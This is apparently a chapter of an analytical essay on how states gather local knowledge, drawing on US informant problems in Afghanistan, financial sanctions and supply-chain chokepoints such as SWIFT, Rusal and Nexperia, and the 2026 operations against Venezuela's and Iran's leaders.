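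### Which errors a better collector would avoid

Germany's main problem was false sources, and a more capable intelligence service would have caught some of them. Anyone who knew Scotland would have queried the litre of wine. But Pujol was unlikely to make such mistakes once he lived in Britain and had MI5's help, and better analysis would not have exposed reports that were correct in every detail the Germans could check. The Germans needed a source that MI5 did not control, such as a decrypted British message. A genuine informant inside the British government might also have worked, as one did for the United States in Venezuela before it seized the president in 2026. Sources can also mislead without a security service behind them, as Afghan villagers did when they denounced personal enemies to American troops as Taliban.

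Better collection would help most when officials distort true reports as they pass them up. A collector that read the FSB's raw poll results and the agents' own messages could bypass every officer with a reason to make them look more favorable. It would still have to work out what the poll answers meant. If it relied on many subordinates and rewarded those who reported success, the distortion would return.

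A ruler who gathers his own information does not depend on his staff to pass on warnings, but he can still dismiss a true one, as Putin dismissed the advice to wait. Sometimes he will do so out of caution. In 1943 Soviet intelligence decided that Anthony Blunt, its spy inside MI5, and the rest of the Cambridge Five must be part of a British deception, because Blunt's material seemed too good to be true. Andrew writes that Moscow did not accept the material as genuine until a few months before the Normandy landings. The Germans would have needed similar suspicion to see through Garbo. But without some independent way to tell the two men apart, a service suspicious enough to reject Garbo would probably have rejected Blunt too.

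## The United States in Afghanistan, 2001 to 2021

For twenty years the United States and its allies held Kabul, paid for most of the Afghan government and controlled the air. Their informants were mostly farmers, policemen and contractors, but American officers found them as hard to judge as trained spies. In August 2021 the Taliban, the Islamist movement the Americans had driven from power in 2001, took Kabul nine days after capturing the first provincial capital of their offensive.

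The opening campaign needed very little local knowledge. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States wanted to destroy al-Qaeda and remove the Taliban government that sheltered it. A few hundred American soldiers and intelligence officers, supported by bombers, helped Afghan militias overthrow the Taliban in about two months. In the southern province of Helmand, militias led by Sher Mohammad Akhundzada and his allies were mainly responsible for the overthrow, according to the Combating Terrorism Center's *The Micro Level of Civil War*. Akhundzada became governor and used the office to sideline his rivals. Like Tlaxcala's leaders, he supplied fighters who knew the area and expected power in return.

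*What We Need to Learn* (2021), a report by SIGAR, the inspector general who audited reconstruction for Congress, describes how the mission against al-Qaeda later expanded into defeating the Taliban and building a government that Afghans would trust. The United States spent $145 billion on rebuilding and $837 billion on fighting. More than 2,400 American soldiers, 66,000 Afghan soldiers and 48,000 Afghan civilians died. To win villagers over, the new government had to protect them and settle their disputes, which required knowing who they were and what they were quarrelling about.

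### Reports that nobody at headquarters read

*Fixing Intel* (Flynn, Pottinger and Batchelor, 2010) gave a damning account of what military intelligence had learned in eight years. Major General Michael Flynn was the coalition's senior intelligence officer in Afghanistan, so he was criticising his own organisation. Its analysts charted insurgent networks and its drones watched the roads for men burying bombs, but its staff could not say who owned the land, who held real power in a district, or whether a contractor had built the irrigation works it was paid to build. One operations officer said his side's understanding was "no more than fingernail deep". Some battalion officers learned more from American newspapers than from their regional headquarters.

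Much of the missing knowledge was already in writing. Soldiers and aid workers had typed up terabytes of patrol notes, surveys and minutes of meetings with elders, but these were scattered across separate networks and forgotten hard drives, and analysts at headquarters rarely looked for them. A tireless reader with access to all these files could have corrected much of this failure without interviewing any Afghans.

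The paper's best evidence that local knowledge can be acquired on demand comes from Nawa, a Helmand district of 70,000 farmers. In June 2009 the few foreign troops there could not walk a kilometre from their base without coming under fire, and farmers would not look them in the eye. 800 US Marines arrived on 2 July and spread out on foot. Their intelligence officers sent analysts to live with the infantry companies. Every night each analyst read out over the radio what his company had learned that day, and the deputy intelligence officer sent back new questions.

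The Marines first asked about roads, wells and markets, and later about quarrels between villages and what people thought of the Taliban. They learned that village elders resented the Taliban for giving the elders' authority to young fighters and mullahs, and they helped the district governor revive the elders' council. Five months after the Marines arrived, roadside bomb incidents had fallen by 90%.

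Flynn and his colleagues were promoting a reform and chose a success to illustrate it. They also admit that Nawa was lucky in its governor and had one soldier or policeman for every 50 residents. At that ratio, a country of about 30 million people would have needed some 600,000 soldiers and police, and American troop numbers peaked at around 100,000. The method depended on troops because farmers began to talk only when they felt safe from the Taliban. Even then, information passed poorly up to headquarters, which found out about Nawa from American journalists. One of the three authors had to fly there to get the full story.

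### Starting again every year

Soldiers and officials took much of what they learned home with them. SIGAR's *Staffing the Mission* (2024) reports that about 832,000 American soldiers served in Afghanistan, typically on tours of less than a year. Between 2003 and 2009, eight National Guard units took over the training of the Afghan army in succession. In 2013, newly arrived staff ordered $195.2 million worth of cargo trucks for that army, unaware that their predecessors had already placed an identical order. One senior official described how each new unit would call its task difficult, report progress halfway through and leave believing it had turned a corner, only for its replacement to call the task difficult again.

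Longer tours might not have helped much. Security rules kept most civilian officials inside their compounds. Rory Stewart, a former British diplomat, told SIGAR that in that position you were "very much held prisoner by your Afghan interpreter". NATO's headquarters employed a few civilians who had spent seven years or more in the country, but according to the security analyst Jonathan Schroden, nobody listened to them, because they kept explaining why a commander's plan would be harder than it looked.

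Planners could have prevented some mistakes without an informant. SIGAR reports that they placed American-funded schools on steep slopes and in riverbeds, which they could have avoided by looking at a topographic map. Other mistakes persisted after officials understood them. The United States spent over $1 billion on Afghan justice, about 90% of it on formal courts, although Afghans settled an estimated 80 to 90% of civil disputes informally. In Marjah, a part of Helmand that American troops cleared in 2010, officials of the formal courts heard five cases in their first year. The Taliban offered quick judgments under rules people already knew. The State Department had acknowledged the importance of informal justice by 2009. But Barnett Rubin, one of its former advisers, said that competing with the Taliban's judges would have meant accepting sharia, or Islamic law, which was politically impossible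 for the United States.

### Neighbours who became Taliban

Mike Martin, a British army captain, served two years in Afghanistan and became fluent in Pashto, the main language of Helmand. The British Ministry of Defence then sponsored his doctoral research into what had gone wrong there, according to The World's *No one in the West understood what the war in Afghanistan was really about* (2014). His book, *An Intimate War*, draws on 150 interviews in Pashto. Helmandis described a conflict more than thirty years old in which the same families fought over land, water and power, whichever labels they used at the time. The foreigners saw it as a government fighting an insurgency.

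This gave residents a use for foreign soldiers. A review on War on the Rocks, a military affairs website, retells an example from Martin's book. American special forces offered bounties for members of the Taliban, and people collected them by naming their neighbours, whom the Americans flew to the prison camp at Guantánamo Bay. The reviewer had served in Martin's unit and found the account familiar, so he is well informed but not independent. Martin's interviewees may also have had their own reasons to describe a neighbour as an innocent victim of a feud. Still, paying bounties for names before checking them rewards false accusations.

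The political scientist Stathis Kalyvas has a theory of why armies keep relying on such accusations. *A Theory of Irregular War I* (Kalyvas 2006), a chapter of his book on violence in civil wars, deals with wars without front lines, in which fighters hide among civilians. It opens with a remark by an American lieutenant in Afghanistan: "You can't tell who's who."

An army that cannot identify its enemies can punish whole villages or families, which Kalyvas calls indiscriminate violence. This takes little information, but Kalyvas argues in *The Paradox of Terrorism in Civil War* that it often backfires. If soldiers might kill a villager whatever he does, he gains nothing by obeying them and may be safer with the rebels. Most armies eventually turn to selective violence, punishing particular people for what they have done. To identify those people, they need the neighbours, who know their names.

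Kalyvas expects people to denounce others where it is useful and safe. Denouncers may support the army, want a reward or want to be rid of a rival. Their safety depends on who controls the village. Where rebels are strong, they can find and kill an informer. Where the two sides are evenly matched, neither can protect him. Where the army has complete control, informing is safe, but few rebels remain to inform on. Kalyvas therefore predicts that an army will carry out most of its selective violence in places it mostly but not completely controls, and surprisingly little in the most evenly contested villages. He tested this prediction against the violence in villages in southern Greece during the civil war of the 1940s, and the evidence fit it fairly well.

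If Kalyvas is right about when civilians inform, an outside army will get the fewest names in contested villages, where it most wants them. It will get more names where it is stronger, but the residents it protects there can also lie safely. Kalyvas points out in *The Ontology of "Political Violence"* that killings in civil wars often follow private and local conflicts rather than the division the war is supposedly about. In Helmand, an army that relied on residents to identify its enemies could easily have been helping those residents remove their own enemies instead.

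### How much one informant's word is worth

Even an honest and fairly accurate informant can produce mostly false accusations when insurgents are rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 of 10,000 villagers are insurgents and an informant classifies each person correctly 90% of the time. He would name 90 of the insurgents, but also 10% of the other 9,900 villagers, or 990 people. If soldiers arrested everyone he named, only about 8% of the people they arrested would be insurgents.

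Suppose the soldiers arrest only people whom a second, equally accurate informant also names, and his mistakes are independent of the first man's. He confirms 90% of the 90 insurgents, which leaves 81, and 10% of the 990 others, which leaves 99. The share of insurgents among those arrested rises from 8% to 45%. A third independent informant would raise it to 88%, but the soldiers would then miss 27 of the 100 insurgents.

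Two members of the same faction would not provide this benefit. If they have the same enemies and tell the same story, they name the same 1,080 people, and their agreement is no better evidence than agreement among German agents whose reports a single British committee had approved. Partial copying is nearly as harmful. The fourth row below shows the result if the second man repeats the first man's answer for half the villagers and judges the rest for himself.

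| Whom the soldiers arrest | Insurgents | Others | Share who are insurgents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone whom one informant names | 90 | 990 | 8% |
| Those whom two independent informants name | 81 | 99 | 45% |
| Those whom three independent informants name | 73 | 10 | 88% |
| Those whom two informants name, the second copying half his answers | 86 | 545 | 14% |
| Those whom two informants with identical answers name | 90 | 990 | 8% |

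Real informants usually name a few people they know rather than classifying ten thousand, and they may be much more than 90% accurate. They can also report things that soldiers can check, such as where someone has buried weapons. But many accusations can't be checked this way, and then the soldiers need a second source. They could look for one in a rival faction, as Cortés did, but they would first have to know which factions existed and who belonged to each. In Helmand, they lacked this long-tail knowledge.

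### Phone calls and local recruits

Tips can still do insurgents serious harm. *Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?* (Shapiro and Weidmann 2015) studies the spread of mobile phones in Iraq between 2004 and 2009. Phones might have helped either side, since insurgents could use them to coordinate attacks and set off bombs, and residents could use them to report insurgents without being seen talking to a soldier.

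Shapiro and Weidmann matched the opening dates of 1,859 phone towers with military records of attacks on American, allied and Iraqi government forces, comparing the 120 days before and after each tower opened. Some towers brought a signal to new areas, while others only added capacity where phones already worked. Attacks fell clearly only around the towers that brought new coverage. If companies had simply built towers in places that were becoming calmer, attacks should have fallen around both kinds. Where at least half of a tower's area was newly covered, there were about 0.7 fewer attacks every fifteen days, a drop of around 40%, relative to the change around the other towers. A tower cost between $50,000 and $200,000.

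American forces could also track phones and listen to calls, so tips may not explain the whole effect. Shapiro and Weidmann reason that interception would mostly help catch senior insurgents, who operated across a wide area, so it would not particularly reduce attacks close to a new tower. The local drop therefore suggests that people living nearby gave tips. This inference is indirect because the military keeps its records of tips secret. But mortar and rocket attacks increased around some of the new towers, perhaps because insurgents had switched to weapons they could fire from farther away.

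The Taliban feared that villagers would inform on them by phone, so they ordered companies to switch off their towers at night and destroyed some of the towers. Violence also influenced where and when companies built, which makes the effect of phone coverage on violence hard to measure in Afghanistan. In Africa, other researchers have found slightly more conflict after phone coverage arrives. Shapiro and Weidmann suspect that many governments there can't act on tips, and that violence is more likely to reach the news from places with phones.

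An army can also lose its informants through its own mistakes. Shaver and Shapiro (2017) summarise research from Iraq which found that insurgent attacks increased after coalition forces killed civilians and decreased after insurgents did, as we would expect if residents respond to harm from one side by helping the other. In Afghanistan, people who said that foreign troops had harmed them were more likely to support the Taliban. A study of Chechnya found the opposite pattern, so this doesn't happen everywhere. Where it does, soldiers who harm civilians by acting on a false tip may lose several accurate tips as a result.

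Another way to get local knowledge is to recruit people who have it. *Are Coethnics More Effective Counterinsurgents?* (Lyall 2010) compares sweeps of Chechen villages between 2000 and 2005, in which soldiers searched for insurgents. After sweeps by Chechens who fought for Russia, some of them former insurgents, insurgent attacks fell by about 40% relative to similar sweeps by Russians alone. Lyall's tentative explanation is that Chechen soldiers could tell who the insurgents were and could make threats that villagers believed. The Kananga chiefs could pass on part of their advantage in half a day. A Chechen soldier could likewise have given a Russian officer names, but he could not have passed on his ability to frighten people who knew him.

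From about 2011, the United States expanded the Afghan Local Police, a village militia. According to the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction, some units were existing militias under a new name, and others included Taliban fighters who had agreed to change sides while keeping their weapons. The militia was poorly trained, Afghans accused it of serious abuses, and in some places it made life more dangerous. Its men had the local knowledge that the Americans lacked, but they could also use their new guns and official standing in local feuds.

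### Whether ignorance lost the war

The United States may have lost the war for reasons that had little to do with village politics. Taliban leaders spent much of it in Pakistan, where they could rest, recruit and plan beyond the reach of American ground troops. American officials knew this, and a complete register of Helmand's landowners would not have helped them close the border. SIGAR's report mentions Pakistan only in passing, but SIGAR was auditing American reconstruction, so the report is poor evidence of how much the sanctuary mattered.

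Corruption is harder to separate from American ignorance. American officials tended to see it as the crimes of individual Afghans, when it was how the country's patronage networks worked. Security contractors hired to protect American convoys and projects used part of the money to pay insurgents not to attack. One official told SIGAR that Afghans had "played" his team "all the time". Better information would have exposed some of these arrangements sooner. But American agencies worked with warlords despite recognising the danger, because they needed the warlords' help.

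Akhundzada's case shows why exposing a corrupt ally might not have been enough. He lost the governorship in 2006 for heroin trafficking, and later claimed to have sent 3,000 of his men to the Taliban because he could no longer pay them. Even if he exaggerated, the foreigners had learned what their intermediary was doing but still had no way to manage without him. The British in Nigeria had faced a milder version of this problem with their court clerks.

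Lack of will is a less convincing explanation by itself, given that the United States stayed for two decades and spent nearly a trillion dollars. But its commitment was always short-term. SIGAR describes the reconstruction as twenty separate one-year efforts. After the United States agreed with the Taliban in February 2020 to withdraw, Afghan commanders had good reason to expect a Taliban victory, and in 2021 many surrendered or made deals without much fighting. They behaved like the officers in Singh's theory of coups, who back whichever side they expect to win. Knowing each commander's family history might have helped predict who would give up first, but it would not have given any of them a reason to keep fighting.

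The strongest objection to blaming the defeat on ignorance is that the Afghan government lost too, although its officials spoke the languages and often knew the families involved. But officials in Kabul or a provincial capital could be strangers in a remote district. Jabar Naimee, who governed four provinces, told SIGAR that in most districts "we never even heard the real problems of the people". The government also depended on American aircraft, maintenance and money, which it was losing as the Taliban advanced.

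Ignorance probably did more to make the war longer, costlier and crueller than to decide who won. Stewart told SIGAR that local knowledge might have led to a better and more limited strategy, but he did not say that it could have changed the outcome. If the American government had understood Helmand in 2002, it might have continued to hunt al-Qaeda but stayed out of disputes over land and water that its soldiers could not judge.

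## Sanctions and export controls: power over financial and supply hubs

US financial sanctions support the chokepoint view better than any other modern case. While American officers in Helmand could not find out who owned the land, Treasury officials in Washington were cutting foreign banks and companies off from much of the world economy. They could do this without interpreters or village elders because they had power over a few institutions that almost everyone else had to use.

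Farrell and Newman (2019) called this kind of power weaponized interdependence. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines it as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others.

### Why networks grow hubs

Farrell and Newman argue that networks usually become more lopsided with time, whereas earlier writers on globalisation, such as Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, expected trade and finance to develop many rival hubs and become more balanced. Hubs grow, without anyone having to plan it, because a new bank gains most by connecting to banks that already have many connections, and a payment service becomes more useful with every customer who joins. Firms at the centre also see more business and learn from it, which gives others a further reason to deal with them. Once a hub exists, a customer who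 wants to leave must persuade many others to leave at the same time.

SWIFT, the messaging service through which banks send each other payment instructions, grew in this way. In the early 1970s the bank now called Citibank was developing its own messaging system, and its competitors in Europe and America were afraid of depending on it. They founded SWIFT as a cooperative in 1973 and put its headquarters near Brussels to stay out of the rivalry between New York and London. By 2016 about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries depended on it to send over 6.5 billion messages a year.

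A state with legal or physical power over a hub can read what passes through it. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people could watch everyone else. The state can also shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. Even a state with the hub on its territory needs laws and agencies that can give the hub orders. When Farrell and Newman wrote, the United States could make its internet companies hand over data but had no legal means of making them cut off a foreign country.

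### A dollar payment, step by step

Suppose a company in Istanbul owes a supplier in São Paulo a million dollars. Neither company is American, and the goods never pass through the United States.

1. The Istanbul company tells its bank to pay.
2. That bank keeps dollars in an account at a large New York bank, known as its correspondent. It sends the correspondent a SWIFT message with the names of the payer and the payee, their account details and the amount.
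3. The correspondent takes the money out of the Istanbul bank's account and passes it, through an American clearing system, to the New York bank where the São Paulo bank keeps its own dollars.
4. The second New York bank credits the São Paulo bank, which credits the supplier.

SWIFT carries only the instructions for a dollar payment. The money itself moves between two banks that must obey American law, so the United States can block the transfer. Fishman notes in Foreign Affairs that nearly 90% of foreign exchange transactions involve the dollar. Few large banks anywhere can do without a correspondent bank in New York.

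Officials in Washington have probably never heard of the Istanbul company. The New York banks check the names in the message against the Treasury's sanctions list, but they see only what the Istanbul bank wrote. If the company is secretly buying for someone on the list, the person best placed to notice is a bank employee in Istanbul who has seen the owner's papers and knows what he normally trades. Anti-money-laundering rules require banks in most countries to identify their customers. The United States gives them a further reason to look closely, since it can fine them or cut off their access to dollars. It therefore gets its local knowledge from foreign banks, which provide it to keep their access to the hub.

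However, banks can evade these checks by withholding information. The French bank BNP Paribas pleaded guilty in 2014 to moving billions of dollars through the American financial system for clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba, and agreed to pay almost $9 billion. Its staff had left names out of payment messages, so American banks could not check them against the sanctions list. The court clerks of south-eastern Nigeria also misled British officers by leaving out information.

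Large fines also encourage the opposite error, because a bank that can't cheaply tell honest customers from dishonest ones may drop both. In 2013 Barclays, citing the risk of money laundering, moved to close the accounts of many money-transfer firms, including one that Somalis abroad used to support their families. A government that monitors payment messages will not easily notice this kind of mistake, because there are no messages for payments that were never made.

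SWIFT's managers realised early that governments might want its records. In 1992 the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, asked for access. SWIFT refused, compared itself to a telephone operator and told the task force to ask the banks. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury issued subpoenas, which were hard to resist because SWIFT kept a copy of its records in Virginia. For years SWIFT secretly supplied data that investigators used to trace terrorist groups' finances.

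Iranian banks' loss of access to SWIFT in 2012 illustrates the chokepoint effect. Nineteen Iranian banks were using SWIFT in 2010. In February 2012 a US Senate committee backed a measure that would have allowed sanctions on SWIFT. In March the European Union, which had its own concerns about Iran's nuclear programme, prohibited SWIFT from serving the Iranian banks the EU had listed, and SWIFT disconnected them. Officials needed to know little more than which banks to list, but they also needed courts and regulators that SWIFT had to obey. An outsider without these would have to hack the hub, bribe its staff or take over the government that regulates it.

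### Rusal and the price of aluminium

A government can control the dollar without knowing what will happen when it uses that control on a particular company. On 6 April 2018 the Treasury imposed sanctions on Oleg Deripaska, a Russian billionaire, and on companies he controlled, including the aluminium producer Rusal. Americans had to wind down their business with Rusal. The shipping insurer UK P&I Club explained in *U.S modifies russian sanctions against united company Rusal* that the United States could also punish foreigners for any "significant transaction" with the company.

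Rusal made 3.7 million tonnes of aluminium in 2017, according to Argus' *US to lift Rusal sanctions in January*, or about 6% of the world's supply. The Treasury gave other firms one month to end some kinds of business with Rusal and two months to end others. The Carnegie Endowment (2018) points out that these deadlines make sense if one producer's metal is as good as another's. Farrell and Newman's theory would not have singled out Rusal either, because it excludes commodities that many suppliers sell.

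But Rusal also sold alumina, the white powder from which smelters make aluminium. A smelter can't pause while its owner looks for a new supplier, because the contents of its furnaces would solidify. Rusal's refinery at Aughinish in Ireland made about 30% of the European Union's alumina, according to AlCircle's *US sanctions on Rusal puts future of Aughinish Alumina under pressure*. Alumina prices more than doubled, and aluminium rose by a quarter to a seven-year high of $2,718 a tonne. Buyers could not always substitute one kind of aluminium for another. Argus found that the American premium for extrusion billet, which factories press into shapes such as window frames, jumped by 33% in a week, while the premium for standard metal rose only slightly. Other events also contributed to the turmoil. The world's largest alumina refinery, in Brazil, had already halved its output, and new American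 tariffs had unsettled buyers.

The Treasury learned about the damage quickly because the people losing money complained. According to The World's *How a Russian aluminum giant escaped the noose of US sanctions* (2018), the mining company Rio Tinto went directly to the sanctions office, and Boeing brought up aluminium prices with the government. Some carmakers worried about palladium, which Rusal doesn't produce, because Rusal owned more than a quarter of a company that does. These firms had reason to exaggerate, but officials could check their complaints against public prices.

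On 23 April, 17 days after the announcement, the Treasury extended the deadline to 23 October. Aluminium fell by as much as 9.4%, its steepest drop on record, according to BreakingNews.ie's *US eases fears over Aughinish jobs*. Steven Mnuchin, the treasury secretary, justified the extension by citing "the impact on our partners and allies". He also insisted that the impact had been expected, according to Engineering News' *Trump sanction hammer tested as US retreats from Rusal penalty*. Although a harsh start followed by relief can be a deliberate tactic, it is hard to see why officials first allowed so little time if they had expected European smelters to run short of alumina.

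The same article quotes another defence, that the government can impose very powerful sanctions and soften their effects as more information comes in. This policy relies on acquiring knowledge on demand. It worked in that officials learned within three weeks what they had missed, but they learned it by causing the damage, and some 650 workers at Aughinish spent those weeks not knowing whether they would keep their jobs. The method is much more dangerous when the first step can't be reversed.

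The Treasury lifted the sanctions on 27 January 2019, and aluminium soon traded near $1,880. In return, Deripaska had agreed to reduce his stake to below half and the companies to overhaul their boards. The Irish refinery's importance was well known by the time the European Union considered sanctions on it. The EU backed away because aluminium supplies were uncertain, AlCircle reports.

### Nexperia and the cheapest chips in the car

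Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by the Chinese firm Wingtech, makes simple chips that often cost a few cents each. A modern car can contain hundreds of chips like these. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 law to gain the power to block Nexperia's decisions, because it feared that the company's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was moving technology and production to China. An Amsterdam court suspended Zhang a week later. By then China had banned exports of finished chips from Nexperia's Chinese operations.

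Nexperia made most of its wafers, the discs of unfinished chips, in Europe. But about 70% of its shipments came from one plant in Dongguan, in southern China, that assembled and tested the chips, according to the head of its Chinese arm in Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*. Within weeks of China stopping exports, Honda halted production at a factory in Mexico, and carmakers elsewhere were searching for chips. China began to allow exports again in November, and the Dutch government suspended its order on November 19.

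Dutch ministers could have learned about Dongguan by asking Nexperia. It is hard to say whether they overlooked the plant or knew about it and misjudged China's reaction. Carmakers had more reason to be surprised, because they usually buy such chips inside larger parts, from suppliers who bought them from somebody else. Few managers monitor a component that costs a few cents. The industry's dependence on Dongguan was long-tail knowledge, scattered through the purchasing files of many firms, and nobody had much reason to put it together until the chips stopped coming.

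The Dutch authorities gained control of Nexperia's head office but not of its Chinese plants. When head office stopped sending wafers to the Dongguan plant, the Chinese arm found other suppliers and restarted the plant. In October 2026 the Dutch managers still could not get financial information about the Chinese subsidiaries, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia says requests for China financial data met no substantive response* (2026).

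Li (2026), in *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*, reports that Nexperia is suing Wingtech and three other defendants for $2 billion, alleging that they built a competing supply chain. Wingtech rejects the claim. In mid-November the Amsterdam court put new restrictions on Wingtech, and Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that the court-appointed officials overseeing Nexperia will look for buyers for a stake in the company.

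### China's own chokepoint

Fishman argues that a country controls a chokepoint only if it has a near monopoly. The dollar qualifies, as do Nvidia's AI chips, with over 85% of their market, and China's refineries, which process about 90% of the world's rare earths (17 metals, several of which are used in powerful magnets). A government can find chokepoints like these in published statistics, but a search for near monopolies would miss a producer with 6% of the world's aluminium or a packaging plant in Dongguan. The chokepoints that states prepare to use are therefore well documented, while others are noticed only when something disrupts them, as when a ship's anchor cut two cables off Egypt in 2008 and shut down much of the internet in the Middle East and South Asia.

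China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths in April 2025. In October it announced controls on five more and, for the first time, on products made abroad with Chinese rare earths, a method the United States has long used for semiconductors, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Chinese officials can't know which foreign motor contains a particular magnet, so they need exporters and buyers to tell them. Licence applicants have to explain who will use the goods and for what, which lets China watch an industry as well as deny it supplies.

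Farrell and Newman argued in their essay *The Weaponized World Economy*, published the same year, that the United States was starting to experience what it had done to others. An extract in *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, a post on Farrell's newsletter Programmable Mutter, describes Washington easing its threats so that rivals would not cripple important parts of its economy. Events over the following months supported their argument. After President Trump met President Xi Jinping in South Korea in the autumn of 2025, China suspended the October controls for a year as part of a wider trade deal. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that on 9 November 2026 China extended the pause, but only until 10 January 2027. The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November but reached no new agreement on rare earths. The licences of April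 2025 are still in force, including those for dysprosium and terbium, which manufacturers need for the magnets in electric cars and missiles.

### Obedience and evasion

Governments have sometimes used hubs to make people meet a specific demand. Deripaska gave up his majority stake, and the United States softened its trade measures. Iran's foreign minister made ending the SWIFT ban a priority in the talks that produced the 2015 nuclear agreement. In each case, a few identifiable people could carry out the demand, and the other side could see whether they had. A government can't use SWIFT to make a village accept a judge, or to find out whether it has. It has more influence if it holds the money and can set conditions for releasing it, as the United States did with Venezuela's oil revenue in 2026. Even then, someone in the country has to spend the money as agreed.

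Deripaska's concession also fell well short of what the United States wanted from Russia. The Treasury had accused him of taking part in Russia's "malign activities" abroad, and changing a company's shareholders did nothing to end those activities.

Sanctions evasion makes detailed knowledge necessary again. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western chips continued to reach Russian arms makers through small trading companies in Hong Kong, Turkey and elsewhere, many of them founded after the sanctions began. Investigators have to trace these firms one by one. As a hypothetical example, if they need 26 weeks to identify a front company and its owner needs one week to replace it, the sanctions interrupt the owner's trade for one week in every 27, although the owner also has to pay the middlemen. If faster searching cut the investigation to two weeks, trade would stop for one week in every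 three. But an owner who keeps a spare company ready would lose no time in either case.

Some of the facts needed to enforce sanctions are not in any register. Baker McKenzie's *US government issues general license authorizing US persons to engage in transactions* explains that American sanctions on Rusal also covered every company in which it owned at least half. The same rule applies to other targets. If a man under sanctions owns 60% of one company, and that company owns 60% of a second, the rule covers both. If he sells 11% of the first to his cousin, he keeps 49% and the rule covers neither, unless the sale is a sham. To find that out, an investigator has to know whether the cousin paid for the shares and whose instructions he follows. Willkie's *Rusal and two other energy companies removed from SDN list* (2019) reports that the Treasury dealt with this problem by requiring Rusal and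 two other companies to accept continuing audits and reporting as terms of their removal from the sanctions list. The Treasury could demand this of a few large companies that badly wanted to return to the market, but a trading firm with two employees can close and reopen under another name.

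## The removal of leaders in Venezuela and Iran in 2026

After years of American sanctions failed to dislodge the governments of Venezuela and Iran, the United States used force against their leaders. On 3 January 2026 American commandos seized Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president, in Caracas. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and Israeli aircraft killed Ali Khamenei, its supreme leader since 1989. The attackers knew exactly where each man was. By July, Maduro's former deputy was consulting the American secretary of state about who should be her defence minister, while Iran was still fighting under Khamenei's son.

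### The raid on Caracas

Axios' *How the operation to take out Venezuela's Maduro unfolded* reports that for months the Trump administration preferred that Maduro step down voluntarily. Maduro was willing to negotiate but not to leave. Meanwhile, a small CIA team that had been in Venezuela since August 2025 tracked his movements and habits. General Dan Caine, the most senior US military officer, said afterwards that the United States knew where Maduro lived and travelled, what he ate and wore, and about his pets. Special forces rehearsed on a replica of his compound.

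The CIA had also recruited a source inside the Venezuelan government who tracked Maduro until moments before his capture, according to a New York Times report summarised in L'Orient Today's *CIA source within the Venezuelan government helped locate Maduro* (2026). Stealth drones watched Maduro almost constantly, so the CIA could check what its source said about his location. American soldiers in Afghanistan rarely had such a good way to check a villager's claim that his neighbour belonged to the Taliban. Nobody has explained publicly why the source helped, but the United States was offering $50 million for information leading to Maduro's arrest.

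President Trump gave the order at 10:46 p.m. Washington time on 2 January. Helicopters reached the compound at 1:01 a.m., with 150 aircraft supporting the operation, and by 3:29 a.m. the raiders were back over the sea with Maduro and his wife. No American died. Cuba acknowledged losing 32 members of its armed forces and intelligence services, according to Just Security's *U.S. Intelligence in a Post-Maduro Venezuela* (2026). Maduro had boasted in September that the Americans could not hack his Chinese phone, but the phone did not protect him from an informant.

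The raid required very detailed local knowledge, though only about one man and the people around him. The United States also needed to know whom the Venezuelan army would obey the next morning.

### Finding a successor

CIA analysts had considered who could govern if Maduro lost power. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *CIA Concluded Regime Loyalists Were Best Placed* (2026), reported that they favoured senior members of his government, including Vice President Delcy Rodríguez, to keep the country stable in the near term. Fakti.bg, a Bulgarian news site, reports that Trump received the assessment weeks before the raid. The analysts doubted that the opposition leaders Edmundo González and María Corina Machado could control the security forces, although many governments regarded González as the real winner of the 2024 presidential election.

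This was a judgement about who could keep order, and Rodríguez might have been able to do that without being willing to obey Washington. The Algemeiner's *US Intelligence Raises Doubts About Venezuela Leader’s Cooperation* (2026) cites two sources who said that concerns about her reliability predated the operation. Axios found that the military plan was much more finely tuned than the political one.

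The fullest account of what happened next is *How Marco Rubio is running Venezuela from afar* (Pager and Kurmanaev, 2026), a New York Times article based on interviews with more than a dozen officials and people close to the two governments. According to the article, Secretary of State Marco Rubio telephoned Rodríguez shortly after the capture and gave her a choice between working with the United States and facing a wider attack on Venezuela's infrastructure, military bases and senior officials. After some negotiation, she agreed to work with the United States. In public that day, she still called Maduro the legitimate president and said Venezuela would be nobody's colony. Within days she had taken office as interim president and said she would cooperate, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *A Guide to Maduro’s Capture and Venezuela’s Uncertain Future* (2026).

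The deal may have predated that phone call. Runrun.es' *«Nunca he deseado participar en elecciones» y otras revelaciones de Delcy Rodríguez* (2026) summarises a November New Yorker article suggesting that a former American envoy, Mauricio Claver-Carone, and an intelligence adviser, Jessica Bedoya, arranged both Maduro's removal and the choice of Rodríguez. Rodríguez denies any part in the capture and says she was on Margarita island, more than 330 kilometres from Caracas.

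If the deputy had agreed beforehand to take over, the Americans knew they had a willing successor. If not, they were gambling that she would rather take office than face bombardment, even though she had just watched them seize her president. Pager and Kurmanaev's account suggests a gamble, but an earlier deal would have embarrassed her, and both sides would have had reason to hide it.

### Control through the existing government

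The arrangement since then resembles indirect rule. Rubio directs a local ruler whom his government could remove, as a British Resident did in northern Nigeria. But he does so from Washington, and by July he had not visited Venezuela since the raid. Venezuelan ministries, police and local officials still do their work, so the Americans do not need to learn how to run them.

Pager and Kurmanaev report that the US Treasury receives the revenue from most of Venezuela's exports and releases it gradually through the country's private banks. Rubio and his team decide what the government may spend it on and who may spend it. They also draft the licences that exempt companies from American sanctions, which lets them choose who does business in Venezuela. Rodríguez consults Rubio on important appointments. When her foreign minister posted a mild condemnation of the attack on Iran, the Trump administration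 told her it should come down, and he deleted it within hours.

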